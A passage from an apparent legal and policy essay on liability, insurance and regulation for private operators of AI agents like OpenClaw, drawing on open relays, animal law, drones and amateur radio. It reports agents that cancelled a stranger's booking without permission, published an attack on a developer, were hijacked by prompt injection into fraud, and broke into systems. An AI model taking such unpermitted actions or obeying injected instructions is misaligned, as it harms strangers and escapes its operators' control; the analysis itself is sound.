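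Even so, the risk of warning letters and court orders discouraged people from offering open Wi-Fi. Germany's federal government later acknowledged that this risk had contributed to a shortage of open Wi-Fi (Bundesregierung, 2019). The Bundestag's *Third Act amending the Telemedia Act* (2017) was meant to encourage public hotspots. Under the Act, people who provide Wi-Fi generally owe no damages for what users do with it, don't face orders to stop users' infringement, and don't have to pay the costs of such claims. A copyright owner with no other remedy can instead ask them to block access to the infringing material, if that is reasonable and proportionate. Public authorities can't force them to require a password. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the arrangement in 2018, though it left courts free to order a password in a particular case.

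The results are uncertain. The government had no reliable count of hotspots when it reviewed the law in 2019. In a survey it cited, 84% of hotspot users thought free public Wi-Fi had become more common, but 46% still found it insufficient. Wi-Fi providers told the government that they were only slightly relieved, because they didn't know when a court might order them to block something.

Germany gave up a legal claim because open Wi-Fi benefits the public. That reasoning applies less well to agents, since an agent's broad permissions mostly benefit its operator. Germany's experience still shows that even small claims can deter people who have done nothing careless. The court's standard for routers would be too lenient for agents because OpenClaw needs frequent updates, and a duty that ended at installation would excuse the hobbyist for ignoring them.

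### Infected computer, open relay and agent

| | Infected computer | Open relay | Agent with broad permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the risky setting? | Usually nobody, though the owner may have neglected updates | At first the software's developers; after the defaults changed, mostly the operator | The operator, who grants the permissions, and the developers, who set some risky defaults |
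| Does the machine act or only carry traffic? | Acts on an intruder's commands | Carries other people's mail | Acts, and chooses its own steps |
| Does the owner gain from the activity? | No | No; it uses up capacity and damages the owner's reputation | Often from the agent's ordinary work and sometimes from the harmful act, but not from hijacking |
| How visible is the fault? | Hidden from the owner; outsiders may notice the traffic | Anyone can find it with a test message | Scans find exposed control panels, but not permissions or instructions |
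| Who can fix it? | The owner, often with help from an internet provider | The operator, by upgrading or changing a setting | The operator for permissions and updates; the makers for software flaws and the model's weaknesses |
| Can others block it? | Yes, the internet provider can disconnect it | Yes, any receiving server can refuse its mail | Partly; services can close its accounts, but it may look like an ordinary user unless it identifies itself |

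Granting an agent broad permissions resembles leaving a mail relay open because the operator does it deliberately, for convenience, and can undo it in minutes. A closer resemblance is that open relays cause trouble by forwarding mail without checking who sent it, and prompt injection exploits a similar weakness in agents.

The opposite argument is that an open relay lets strangers use it by design, while someone who gives an agent access to her email means it to work only for her. An intruder has to deceive the agent or break in, as with an infected computer, and the agent's owner may see no sign of it. Operators also lost very little by closing a relay, because the server still handled their own users' mail, but taking away an agent's permissions removes much of the reason for having one.

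I think which comparison fits depends on how the intruder got in. An operator who puts an agent's control panel on the public internet without a password has done almost exactly what an open relay's operator did. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) reports that many people exposed their panels although OpenClaw's documentation recommended safer ways to connect. Constantinescu puts more of the blame on "convenience-first defaults". Both explanations are partly right, because the default depends on how the operator installs OpenClaw. An operator whose fully updated agent is compromised through an unknown flaw is much closer to the owner of an infected computer. Prompt injection lies between the two, because the operator didn't let the intruder in but did choose what the intruder could use.

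The history of open relays also shows that blame for an unchanged setting can grow over time. An administrator with an open relay in 1997 was doing what most others did. By 2001, someone still running the same software had missed the safer versions, the published advice and several years of complaints. Keeping her agent's default settings puts the hobbyist closer to the 1997 administrator, but going five months without updates puts her closer to the 2001 one.

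### Harm with no spammer behind it

Unprompted harm has no close parallel in either history. An open relay forwards messages that others write, and an infected computer acts on commands. Someone wanted every piece of spam and every flood of traffic to be sent. But if the operators' accounts are true, nobody wanted the attack on Shambaugh or the cancellation at the gym.

The closest parallel is a mail server that sends failure notices. In August 2002, seven of Hoffman's 500 servers accepted the test message and then sent a notice to the sender address it listed. Spammers forge that address, so the notices often go to people who never sent anything. The server bothers these strangers although neither its operator nor the spammer asked it to. But it does so in response to a spammer's message, under a fixed rule that an administrator can find and switch off. Bird, by contrast, could have read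 all of his agent's settings without finding an instruction to cancel other people's bookings.

This makes the fault much harder to test for. Jared's program tried to send one message through a server, and if the message came back, the relay was open. Aikido's test agent cancelled a stranger's booking in only two of ten runs. If that were the true rate, a tester who ran the agent five times would see no cancellation about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). A blocklist of dangerous agents would therefore include more safe agents by mistake, and miss more dangerous ones, than a list of open relays would with servers. Internet-wide scans wouldn't help, since they can't detect a combative personality file or an instruction to stop asking questions.

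The remedy is also different, because a relay's operator could fix the fault once and leave the server alone, while someone has to keep watching an agent that has chosen a harmful method. The agent's operator can take away the permission it used or require approval for that step, but the agent may find another harmful method with the permissions that remain.

The agent operator's moral position is also weaker. Officials treated relay operators and owners of infected computers gently because they were also victims of the criminals. Bird had no criminal to blame, and he gained a place from the cancellation.

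## Liability without fault, and who can pay

Bird gained his place at another gym member's expense, but to win a negligence claim, that member would have to prove that Bird had been careless. Strict liability removes this requirement. The victim still has to show that the agent caused the harm and that the law compensates that kind of harm, but the operator can't avoid liability by showing that they took every reasonable precaution.

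The argument for holding operators strictly liable has four premises:

1. The operator creates the risk by starting the agent and giving it permissions.
2. The operator takes the benefit of what it does.
3. The operator can choose not to run it, while strangers can't choose to avoid it.
4. Carelessness is hard to prove, because nobody can see why the model chose a harmful step.

Operators do create the risk, but so do developers who choose unsafe defaults and intruders who hijack agents. Cyclists and cooks also create risks without being strictly liable for them. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that strict liability suits people who expose others to much greater risks than those others impose on them. That describes operators today because most other people don't run agents, but it will be less true if most people do.

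The point about benefit is convincing for a personal assistant like Bird's. It is weaker for MJ Rathbun's operator, whose stated aim was to repair scientific software that other people use. The hobbyist gained nothing from the hijacking, but she had benefited from months of sorted mail. Supporters of strict liability would say that whoever enjoys the usual benefits should also bear the occasional losses.

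The fact that an activity is optional is a good reason for strict liability mainly when the activity remains dangerous despite reasonable care. Owning a barbecue is optional, for example, but the owner usually owes only reasonable care. Few hobbyists need an agent, and agents remain dangerous to some extent because no operator can rule out prompt injection. However, nobody has measured how much risk remains when operators are careful.

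Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, warns that opaque designs and long supply chains could make fault and causation hard to prove. This problem mostly affects claims against developers, since a court can judge an operator's setup and supervision without understanding the model. In a claim against an operator, the main obstacle is that the operator holds the logs. For developers, Haykel suggests a milder remedy than liability without fault, which a legislature could extend to operators. Once the victim shows a departure from accepted practice, the defendant has to prove that they had reasonable safeguards, so a careful operator would still have a defence.

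### Keepers of dangerous animals

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares releasing an agent to letting loose a wild animal, and proposes a law modelled on the UK's Animals Act 1971. The user would be the agent's "keeper" and liable without fault if they knew it was dangerous. Krook's examples include an agent with no safeguards and an open-source model that nobody has tested for harmful behaviour.

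Krook merges two rules that the Act keeps apart. One covers dangerous species, meaning those that people in the British Isles don't commonly domesticate and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. A tiger's keeper is liable even if that tiger had always been gentle. The other covers animals such as dogs and horses, and requires the claimant to prove three things:

- The animal was likely to cause damage of that kind unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
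- This was due to a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

Krook concedes that, under the knowledge requirement, a user may not be liable for an agent's first incident, because the user has no reason to think an agent dangerous if it has never misbehaved. The problem is worse when misbehaviour is random and sporadic.

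English courts have partly solved the same problem for horses. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), frightened horses broke out of their field and collided with a car. The House of Lords held their keepers liable, although they had not been careless, because horses normally bolt when frightened. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a horse with no known history of rearing reared and fell on its young rider. The keeper was liable because it was enough to know that horses in general sometimes rear.

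By analogy, an operator would need to know only that agents in general sometimes break rules when something blocks their goal. That knowledge is easier to prove now that the gym and matplotlib cases are widely known, and Bird already knew this about his own agent.

A legislature could make the operators of some agents liable whether or not they knew the agent was dangerous, as the law does for keepers of dangerous animal species. It would be better to define these agents by their permissions than by their model, since the same model is nearly harmless with read-only access and risky with access to a command line. An agent's past conduct is also a less reliable guide to its future conduct than a dog's, because the operator can replace the model at any time.

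### Escapes and abnormally dangerous activities

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's contractors built a reservoir above disused mine shafts, and the water broke through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but he was liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to cause harm if it escaped.

English courts have since narrowed the rule. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined it to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land and excluded claims for personal injury. Using a laptop at home is very unlikely to qualify. The rule also excuses defendants when a stranger maliciously causes the escape. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), a building's occupier was not liable for stock flooded on a lower floor after someone blocked a washbasin and left the tap running. The hobbyist would have the same defence. Australia's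 High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

American law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An agent that handles email and bookings does not create that kind of physical risk. One that controls heavy machinery might qualify, at least until such agents become common.

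None of these models would do much for the victims in the three cases, who suffered no physical harm. To help them, a legislature would have to extend strict liability to financial loss. Judges restricted liability for financial loss in negligence because the claims could be enormous. Operators would face the same risk under strict liability, so the law would probably need to cap damages.

### Treating the agent's acts and intent as the operator's own

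A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further than any of these liability models. It proposes that whoever deploys an AI model be liable for its actions as if they were their own, under both criminal and civil law. Where an offence requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. The post was prompted by the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. It is mainly about companies, but it expressly includes private individuals who run a model such as DeepSeek at home or in the cloud.

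It is unclear how many OpenClaw operators the proposal would cover. Bird ran the agent, but Anthropic ran the model. In the comments, the post's author says that the rule applies only to people who deploy the AI themselves, and that they would be a tiny percentage of users. On that reading, Anthropic would be liable for the cancelled booking, and a hobbyist would be liable only for a model she had downloaded.

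Suppose she had, and she asked Bird's question about the waitlist. If the agent's log showed that it meant to cancel a stranger's booking and recognised that it had no permission, she would be guilty of a computer crime even though she had only asked whether something was possible. She could go to prison, whereas a company would pay a fine. One commenter accepts that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches, but calls it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as if they had bitten someone. The author agrees that individuals deserve more leniency.

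The proposal is based on the rule that a company can be guilty of a crime its employee commits on its behalf. Another commenter points out that American prosecutors seldom charge companies over one-off misconduct by junior staff. An individual employer usually isn't guilty of an employee's crimes, so under the proposal the hobbyist would be worse off than if she had hired a person.

The civil half of the proposal is easier to defend. Under negligence law, people who test an agent or read its logs may create evidence that they knew of a danger, which gives them a reason not to look. Strict liability removes that reason, because they would have to pay for the harm whether or not they knew of the danger. The post's supporters make this point about AI companies, but it applies equally to an operator who tells an agent not to report back.

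### Running agents less often

Negligence law affects how carefully people run agents but does little to limit how many they run. An operator who takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so she has no financial reason to weigh that harm when deciding whether to run the agent. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that strict liability gives people a reason to consider such harm.

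Judge Richard Posner applied similar reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He rejected strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. He explained that strict liability is for accidents that care can't prevent but that people could avoid by moving the activity or doing less of it.

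An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An agent is worth $1,000 a year to its operator, but each year it has a 2% chance of causing a stranger a $200,000 loss, an expected harm of $4,000. Requiring the operator's approval for risky steps would cost $500 a year in time and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm to $1,000. Approval is worthwhile because it prevents $3,000 in expected harm for $500, but the agent would still cost $1,500 a year in time and expected harm, more than the $1,000 it is worth.

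Under negligence law, a wealthy operator would require approval, owe nothing for the remaining harm, and gain $500 by keeping the agent. Under strict liability, she would expect to lose $500 by keeping it, so she would turn it off or remove its riskiest permissions.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it also deters harmless use. Operators can't tell in advance which agents will be harmless, so many would give up a useful one for fear of a rare, ruinous claim, even though an agent that harms nobody costs its operator nothing in damages. In Germany, even small claims discouraged people from sharing their Wi-Fi.

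Strict liability can also discourage people from running useful agents when the benefits go to others. If the agent in the example also fixed software bugs, and the fixes were worth $2,000 a year to strangers, it would be worth running. The operator would still turn it off, because she would pay for the harm and receive nothing for the fixes.

### Operators who cannot pay

All of this assumes that the operator can pay $200,000. If her creditors can reach only $5,000, she can lose no more than that, however large the judgment. Lawyers call such people "judgment-proof". The table compares her with an operator who has $1 million, with both under strict liability.

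| | $1 million in assets | $5,000 in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without approval | $4,000 | $100 |
| Expected payment with approval | $1,000 | $25 |
| Saving from approval | $3,000 | $75 |
| Cost of approval | $500 | $500 |
| Does she require approval? | Yes | No |
| Gain or loss from running the agent | Loss of $500 | Gain of $900 |
| Does she run it? | No | Yes |

The poorer operator runs the more dangerous version, and a victim would recover at most $5,000 of the $200,000. The operator would need about $33,000 in assets before approval saved her more than it cost, and $100,000 before she would give up the agent. Negligence law is slightly better than strict liability at making poorer operators careful, because taking care frees them from liability altogether. Approval then pays for itself once they have $25,000 in assets.

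The German insurers' association, GDV (2025), warns that people who cause harm must pay with their savings, wages and even a later inheritance or lottery win. But many countries protect part of a debtor's wages. In the United States, bankruptcy can also cancel most debts for careless harm, though not for wilful and malicious injury.

Anonymity weakens deterrence in the same way poverty does. If MJ Rathbun's operator thought they had a 1% chance of being identified, a $200,000 liability would have deterred them only as much as a $2,000 liability they were sure to face.

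### What home and personal policies cover

Liability insurance pays damages that the policyholder owes, and often the cost of defending a claim. Many American home policies include some liability coverage, and people can buy an "umbrella" policy with higher limits and broader coverage. PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Umbrella Liability Policy DL 98 01 05 26 Contract Analysis* (2026) reviews the 2026 edition of a standard umbrella policy that many insurers use as a model. None of the policy's standard exclusions mentions AI or computers, although an insurer can add its own exclusions.

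The umbrella policy covers bodily injury, damage to tangible property and "personal injury", which here means wrongs such as libel and invasion of privacy. The matching home policy covers libel only if the customer buys an add-on. According to PropertyCasualty360, the umbrella insurer must also defend the customer against covered claims, even groundless ones.

MJ Rathbun's operator might therefore have been covered if Shambaugh had sued for libel, provided the operator held such a policy and was willing to give the insurer their name. The policy excludes statements that a policyholder publishes, or directs someone to publish, knowing they are false, but an operator who never read the post wouldn't have known its statements were false. The policy also excludes business activities, which can include a sideline that brought in more than $5,000 in the previous year.

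Bird would have no cover for the lost place on the waitlist, because it is neither an injury nor tangible property, and the hobbyist would have none for the man's stolen $4,000. The shop's claim is less clear, because the policy also counts "loss of use" of tangible property as damage, and the shop could say it lost the use of its server. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), an American appeals court accepted a similar argument about a computer that had stopped working properly. But the insurer would pay only what the hobbyist legally owed the shop, which is probably nothing.

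A German policy, in VPV's *Bedingungen und Verbraucherinformationen für die Privathaftpflichtversicherung* (2026), deals with computers more directly. Its clause on the transfer of electronic data excludes claims closely connected with spam and claims for lost money, and both exclusions would apply to the hobbyist's fraudulent messages. The policy pays up to €5,000 a year for violations of someone's personality rights, the nearest German equivalent of defamation. That cover applies only to claims brought in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, so it would not include a suit in an American court.

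The VPV policy also covers new risks as soon as they arise, if the customer reports them within a month of being asked. An agent installed halfway through the year might be covered, subject to the policy's other exclusions. One of these is for "unusual and dangerous" activities, and an insurer could try to apply it to an unsupervised agent with command-line access.

### The new exclusions for AI

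Insurers have moved faster to exclude AI from business policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions from Verisk, which writes the standard American policy forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The definition of generative AI given in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any system that is trained on data and can create text or code, so it covers practically every agent in this field. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for certain other business policies.

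These exclusions would affect a freelancer with a business policy, but not a hobbyist who relies on home insurance. The hobbyist has what insurers call "silent" cover, which exists only because nobody has excluded the risk. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expects most lines of insurance to get some kind of AI exclusion, though she says competition for customers may hold insurers back.

Dog exclusions are a precedent for how home insurance might treat agents. Claims Journal's *Industry Developing Dog Exclusions for Homeowners Policies* (2011) reports on an exclusion that customers had to sign, with advice to identify the dog by more than its name, which the owner could change. An insurer would find it harder to exclude a particular agent, because the operator can change its name, model and personality file in an afternoon.

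Insurance for AI mistakes exists. Stein (2026), in *Corgi will Unternehmen gegen Schäden durch künstliche Intelligenz absichern*, describes an American start-up that develops it for companies. It is unclear whether any insurer offers the same to private individuals, so most hobbyists probably depend on general policies that don't mention agents. They can ask their insurer in writing whether their policy covers damage caused by an agent.

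Insurance for agents is also hard to price. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by the actuary Li, attributes this to thin records of what agents did and behaviour that varies from one run to the next. An insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses and how large the losses are, and there is little such history for hobbyists' agents.

### Compulsory insurance

The law could require operators to buy insurance, as it does with drivers. The UK's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 similarly requires keepers to have a licence and liability insurance.

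Compulsory insurance would address both problems in the table. Victims would get their money, and the operator with $5,000 would face the full cost of the risk through her premium. An insurer would have to charge her at least $4,000 a year without approval and $1,000 with it. Like the wealthy operator, she would find that the agent isn't worth running. This works only if the insurer can check that she has approval turned on. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless customers the same, and she has less reason to be careful once she is insured.

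For most agents, administering the insurance would cost more than the expected harm. The read-only agent in the earlier example had an expected harm of 50 cents a year. If issuing and managing a policy cost $40, nearly all of the premium would go to paperwork. Insurers might also refuse to cover agents whose risk they can't price, in which case requiring insurance would effectively ban those agents.

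An insurance requirement would be harder to enforce for agents than for cars. Police can check a number plate, but nobody can see from outside whether a laptop runs an uninsured agent. Careful operators would buy cover, but the riskiest might not. Britain deals with uninsured drivers through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates their victims with money from motor insurers, and so ultimately from insured drivers. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate harm, so the law would have to decide whether victims get paid when an operator instructed the agent to cause harm.

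Haykel discusses a different solution, a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault. The American programme for vaccine injuries, which the industry finances, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Another fund, for oil spills, can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, which preserves some deterrence. Haykel warns that companies may spend less on safety if a shared fund pays for the harm, and that the safest companies may stay out if joining is voluntary.

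A small levy on the use of commercial models could finance such a fund for losses caused by agents. It would collect money from most hobbyists without having to identify them, although people who run downloaded models at home would not pay it. The fund would still need proof that an agent had caused the loss. It would also need to limit which losses it covers, because small claims, such as one for a missed exercise class, would cost more to process than they were worth.

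Compulsory insurance is easiest to justify for agents that can physically injure people, such as those that control vehicles or machinery. The losses could far exceed what most individuals could pay, and the law already compensates physical injury.

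## Proportionate rules for operators

Compulsory insurance is a heavy requirement, and legislators have lighter ways to protect strangers from most agents. They could publish advice, require safer default settings, make operators register or make them pass a test. A rule is proportionate if it does well on four questions:

- Does it address a real risk to strangers?
- Does it reduce that risk?
- Would something lighter do as well?
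- Can anyone enforce it?

Courts ask similar questions when a government restricts people's rights. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered whether the aim was important enough, whether the measure was rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefits outweighed the effect on people's rights. Rules for agent operators should also be checked for whether they can be enforced, because people can run agents at home without anyone knowing. An unenforceable rule burdens the careful operators who obey it without restraining those who don't.

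### The personal-use exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. *Article 2* exempts individuals who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity", and the definition of a deployer in *Article 3* also excludes them. The legislators acknowledged in *Recital 13* that using an AI system can affect people other than the deployer.

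The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an activity as professional if it regularly brings in money or belongs to a trade, occupation or freelance work. As an example of personal use, they cite an individual who spreads deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) on social media. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* shows that the draft did not extend the personal-use exclusion to public deepfakes that could affect matters of public interest. The final passage on personal use does not include this limit.

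If Bird and the hobbyist had lived in the EU, neither would have had duties as a deployer. MJ Rathbun's operator probably wouldn't have either, because the blog doesn't seem to have earned money. A professional, by contrast, must label unreviewed AI text published to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The exclusion therefore depends on the operator's motives and income, although an attack does the same damage whether or not its publisher makes money.

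The exclusion doesn't cover the duties of providers, who develop an AI system and market it or put it into service under their own name. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required them to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission also wants disclosure of "the person on whose behalf they are acting" for agents. That would have helped Shambaugh, but Article 50 itself doesn't require it.

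It is also unclear who owes this duty for an agent assembled at home. Open-source AI systems have to comply, but the Commission exempts free, open-source components that aren't themselves AI systems. OpenClaw's developers could argue that a framework without a model is only a component. The person who connects it to a model might then be the provider, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. But hobbyists seldom do this under their own name or trademark, so perhaps nobody owes the duty. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and they are unlikely to start with hobbyists.

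Data protection law may require more of individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar exclusion for "purely personal or household" activity, but the Court of Justice interprets it narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court held that the exclusion did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put information about her colleagues on a home page, because anyone on the internet could read it. An operator whose agent researches a named person and posts the results on a public blog is in much the same position. The operator would need a lawful basis for the post and might have to delete it on request, subject to exceptions for journalism and free expression.

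### Bills and official advice elsewhere

California's bar on the autonomy defence covers individuals but gives them no new duties. An older California law forbids anyone to use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. MJ Rathbun did not try to sell anything or influence a vote, and it openly presented itself as an AI agent.

Most of the federal bills introduced in 2026 target companies. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports on a House bill that would create security standards for companies. *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes another that would require automated web crawlers to identify themselves and state their purpose, with civil penalties for violations. The crawler bill might apply to a hobbyist whose agent collects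 data from websites.

A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy could affect individuals much more. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as a way to make technology firms liable. The effect on hobbyists would depend on how the law defines an operator and whether it requires intent. If it covered individuals and didn't require intent, a court could convict someone like Bird, who would probably be acquitted under present law.

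Senator Mark Warner (2026) introduced the most detailed plan for identifying agents, the AI AGENT Act, in July. It would give trusted agents access to large online platforms and create a register at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that platforms would have to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user". Under the June draft, providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers*.

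Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would give users a right to delegate only to agents offered by a provider that meets the bill's conditions. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* adds that platforms could block an agent for being unregistered. The draft wouldn't forbid anyone to run an unregistered agent, but a hobbyist who had assembled one from free software would have no right to use it on these platforms.

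Chinese authorities have addressed individuals more directly. In March 2026, the national cyber emergency centre and an industry association issued recommendations for companies and for OpenClaw's individual users (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). A draft guide on installing, configuring, using and removing such agents covers individuals and organisations that run open-source agents, but excludes commercial products (MLex, 2026, *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*). Consultation on the draft closed on 15 April (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*).

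In May, three Chinese government bodies published a broader policy, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. They want to separate decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Sensitive sectors would face filing requirements, testing and recalls, while everyday uses such as entertainment and office work would rely mostly on self-assessment and platforms' rules. The policy also proposes to "explore" platforms for registering agents and giving them digital identities, but this is a plan for research and doesn't yet oblige hobbyists to register.

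Singapore's official advice is mainly for organisations. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* recommends telling staff what an agent may do and when a human must approve its actions. Australia's notice on the gym case addresses individuals, but it is only advice. In the UK, individuals have to rely on the general law that the Jurisdiction Taskforce described. None of these countries appears to require a private person to register an ordinary agent, get approval for it or pass a test.

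### Six kinds of rule, from lightest to heaviest

1. Published norms tell operators what careful people do. They cost little more than the time it takes to read them.
2. Safe default settings mostly burden the framework's developers, and operators can change them.
3. Labelling requires an agent to identify itself as an agent and give a contact for complaints.
4. Registration requires operators to give a platform or public body their identity.
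5. Prior approval means that somebody examines the agent before it may run.
6. A licence with a test means that somebody examines the operator.

Published norms are easy to ignore, though courts can use them as evidence of what a reasonable operator would have done. Safe defaults work even when operators never read any advice, and they helped close open mail relays.

A contact address could have helped Shambaugh a lot, because he could have asked a person to take the post down on the first day. A label would have done nothing for him, since he already knew that he was dealing with an agent. An address would also have mattered legally, because an operator who has read a complaint can no longer claim ignorance. The address has to reach a human directly. If the hobbyist gave the address of the email account that her agent sorts, an intruder could make the agent delete the complaints.

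Labels are easy to leave out or fake. Engineers are developing a standard, Web Bot Auth, in which agents digitally sign their requests so that websites can check which service or operator sent them. This identifies agents whose operators want them to be recognised, but it doesn't expose an agent that controls an ordinary browser and poses as a person.

### Wikipedia's approval of bots

Wikipedia has long required approval for bots, programs that edit its pages automatically. On the English-language edition, the operator gives the bot its own account, labels it as a bot and names the user responsible for it. A Wikipedia username is enough, so operators don't have to reveal who they are. They describe the task in a public request, and volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group ask questions and usually order a trial, often of about 50 edits. Approval covers only the task described. Operators must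 respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves.

These rules haven't prevented useful bots from running unattended. ClueBot NG removes vandalism without a person approving each edit. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found in a 2013 study that when the bot went offline for several periods in 2011, bad edits took almost twice as long to reverse.

Wikipedia can enforce its rules because it controls the site where the bots act. It publishes a record of every edit, and editors can undo almost any of them. Other websites could copy much of this for agents that use their services, but a site can enforce rules only on its own pages. Wikipedia's editors could block the agent named Tom, for example, but they couldn't stop it from complaining about them on its blog.

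Trials are also less informative for agents than for simpler bots. A trial of 50 runs will almost certainly reveal that an agent cancels strangers' bookings in 20% of runs, but an agent that does something harmful once in 1,000 runs has about a 95% chance of passing (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). The operator may also change the model after the trial, as MJ Rathbun's operator often did, so the trial would have tested a different agent.

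### Recreational drones

American recreational drone flyers must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more. Registration costs $5, lasts three years and covers every drone the person owns. Flyers must put their registration number on the outside of the drone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the registration rule in December 2015. A court struck it down for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December.

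Flyers also take a free online safety test. Anyone who answers a question wrong sees an explanation and can try again, so the test mainly ensures that people have read the rules. The UK has a stricter test of 40 questions with a pass mark of 30. UK rules also distinguish the flyer from the operator, who is responsible for the drone and may be someone else.

Most drones that require registration in the United States must also broadcast an identification code and the positions of the drone and its controls. The public can receive the code, but only the authorities can match it to a name. This is a useful model for AI agents because it makes operators traceable without publishing their names.

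Drone registration has had mixed results. Nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first month, so a cheap and simple rule can reach many hobbyists. But the FAA still receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that police had limited ability to use the broadcast codes. It is hard to tell whether registration made flying safer, because the number of drones was also changing.

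Drones are easier to regulate than agents because inspectors can weigh them and a fairly small number of manufacturers can build in equipment that broadcasts an identification code. An agent's permissions could replace weight as the measure of risk, but nobody can see them from outside. Framework developers could also build in an identification code, but anyone who can edit open-source software can remove it.

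### Amateur radio's automatic stations

Amateur radio is the closest precedent for making one person responsible for a machine that runs unattended. In the United States, applicants for a basic licence must answer at least 26 of 35 exam questions correctly. Licensed amateurs identify their transmissions with a call sign, which anyone can look up in a public database.

Some amateur radio stations run automatically, including repeaters, which receive weak signals and retransmit them at higher power. The control operator, the licensed person responsible for a station's transmissions, doesn't have to be present while it runs automatically but must still make sure it works properly. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) notifies the operator that the station is causing harmful interference, the operator must stop running it automatically until the FCC lets them resume. The operator isn't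 accountable when a repeater inadvertently retransmits someone else's unlawful message.

These rules would suit agents fairly well. An operator could leave an agent unattended but would be responsible for what it did on its own. The hobbyist would not be responsible for the intruder's messages just because her agent sent them. After an official warning, she would have to stop the agent and show that she had fixed the problem. MJ Rathbun's operator could have received such a warning within a day of the attack.

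The licensing system works partly because misuse is noticeable. Other amateurs hear the interference, can often locate its source with directional antennas, and have a reason to protect the frequencies they use. Volunteers monitor the bands and report violations. In 2022 the FCC proposed a $34,000 fine against an amateur accused of interfering with radio traffic during a wildfire in Idaho. An agent's victims have no comparable way to locate it and usually need a company or court to identify its operator.

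Licensing failed for citizens band (CB) radio, a simpler service for the general public. Americans bought millions of CB sets in the 1970s, and many never applied for the required licence. The FCC stopped requiring individual licences in 1983. Agents resemble CB radio more than amateur radio because they are cheap, popular and easy to use without study.

### The case for traceable operators

Shambaugh argues on The Shamblog that reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to blame or ignore. An agent can be copied, edited or deleted, so a bad reputation has little effect on it. He therefore wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners and hold operators liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules. He had difficulty tracing an agent himself, and before its operator came forward he had to ask everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent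 to check whether it was theirs.

Traceability would have made less difference in the other two cases. The gym had Bird's account, and the fraudulent messages came from the hobbyist's own accounts. The victims' main problem in both cases was that the law wouldn't make the operators pay. A register would therefore mainly address the risk from agents that publish or contact people through anonymous accounts.

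#### Anonymity

Many people have good reasons to hide their names online. Someone might use an agent to maintain an anonymous site about an illness or an abusive employer. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, so a US law requiring operators to publish their names would face a serious challenge.

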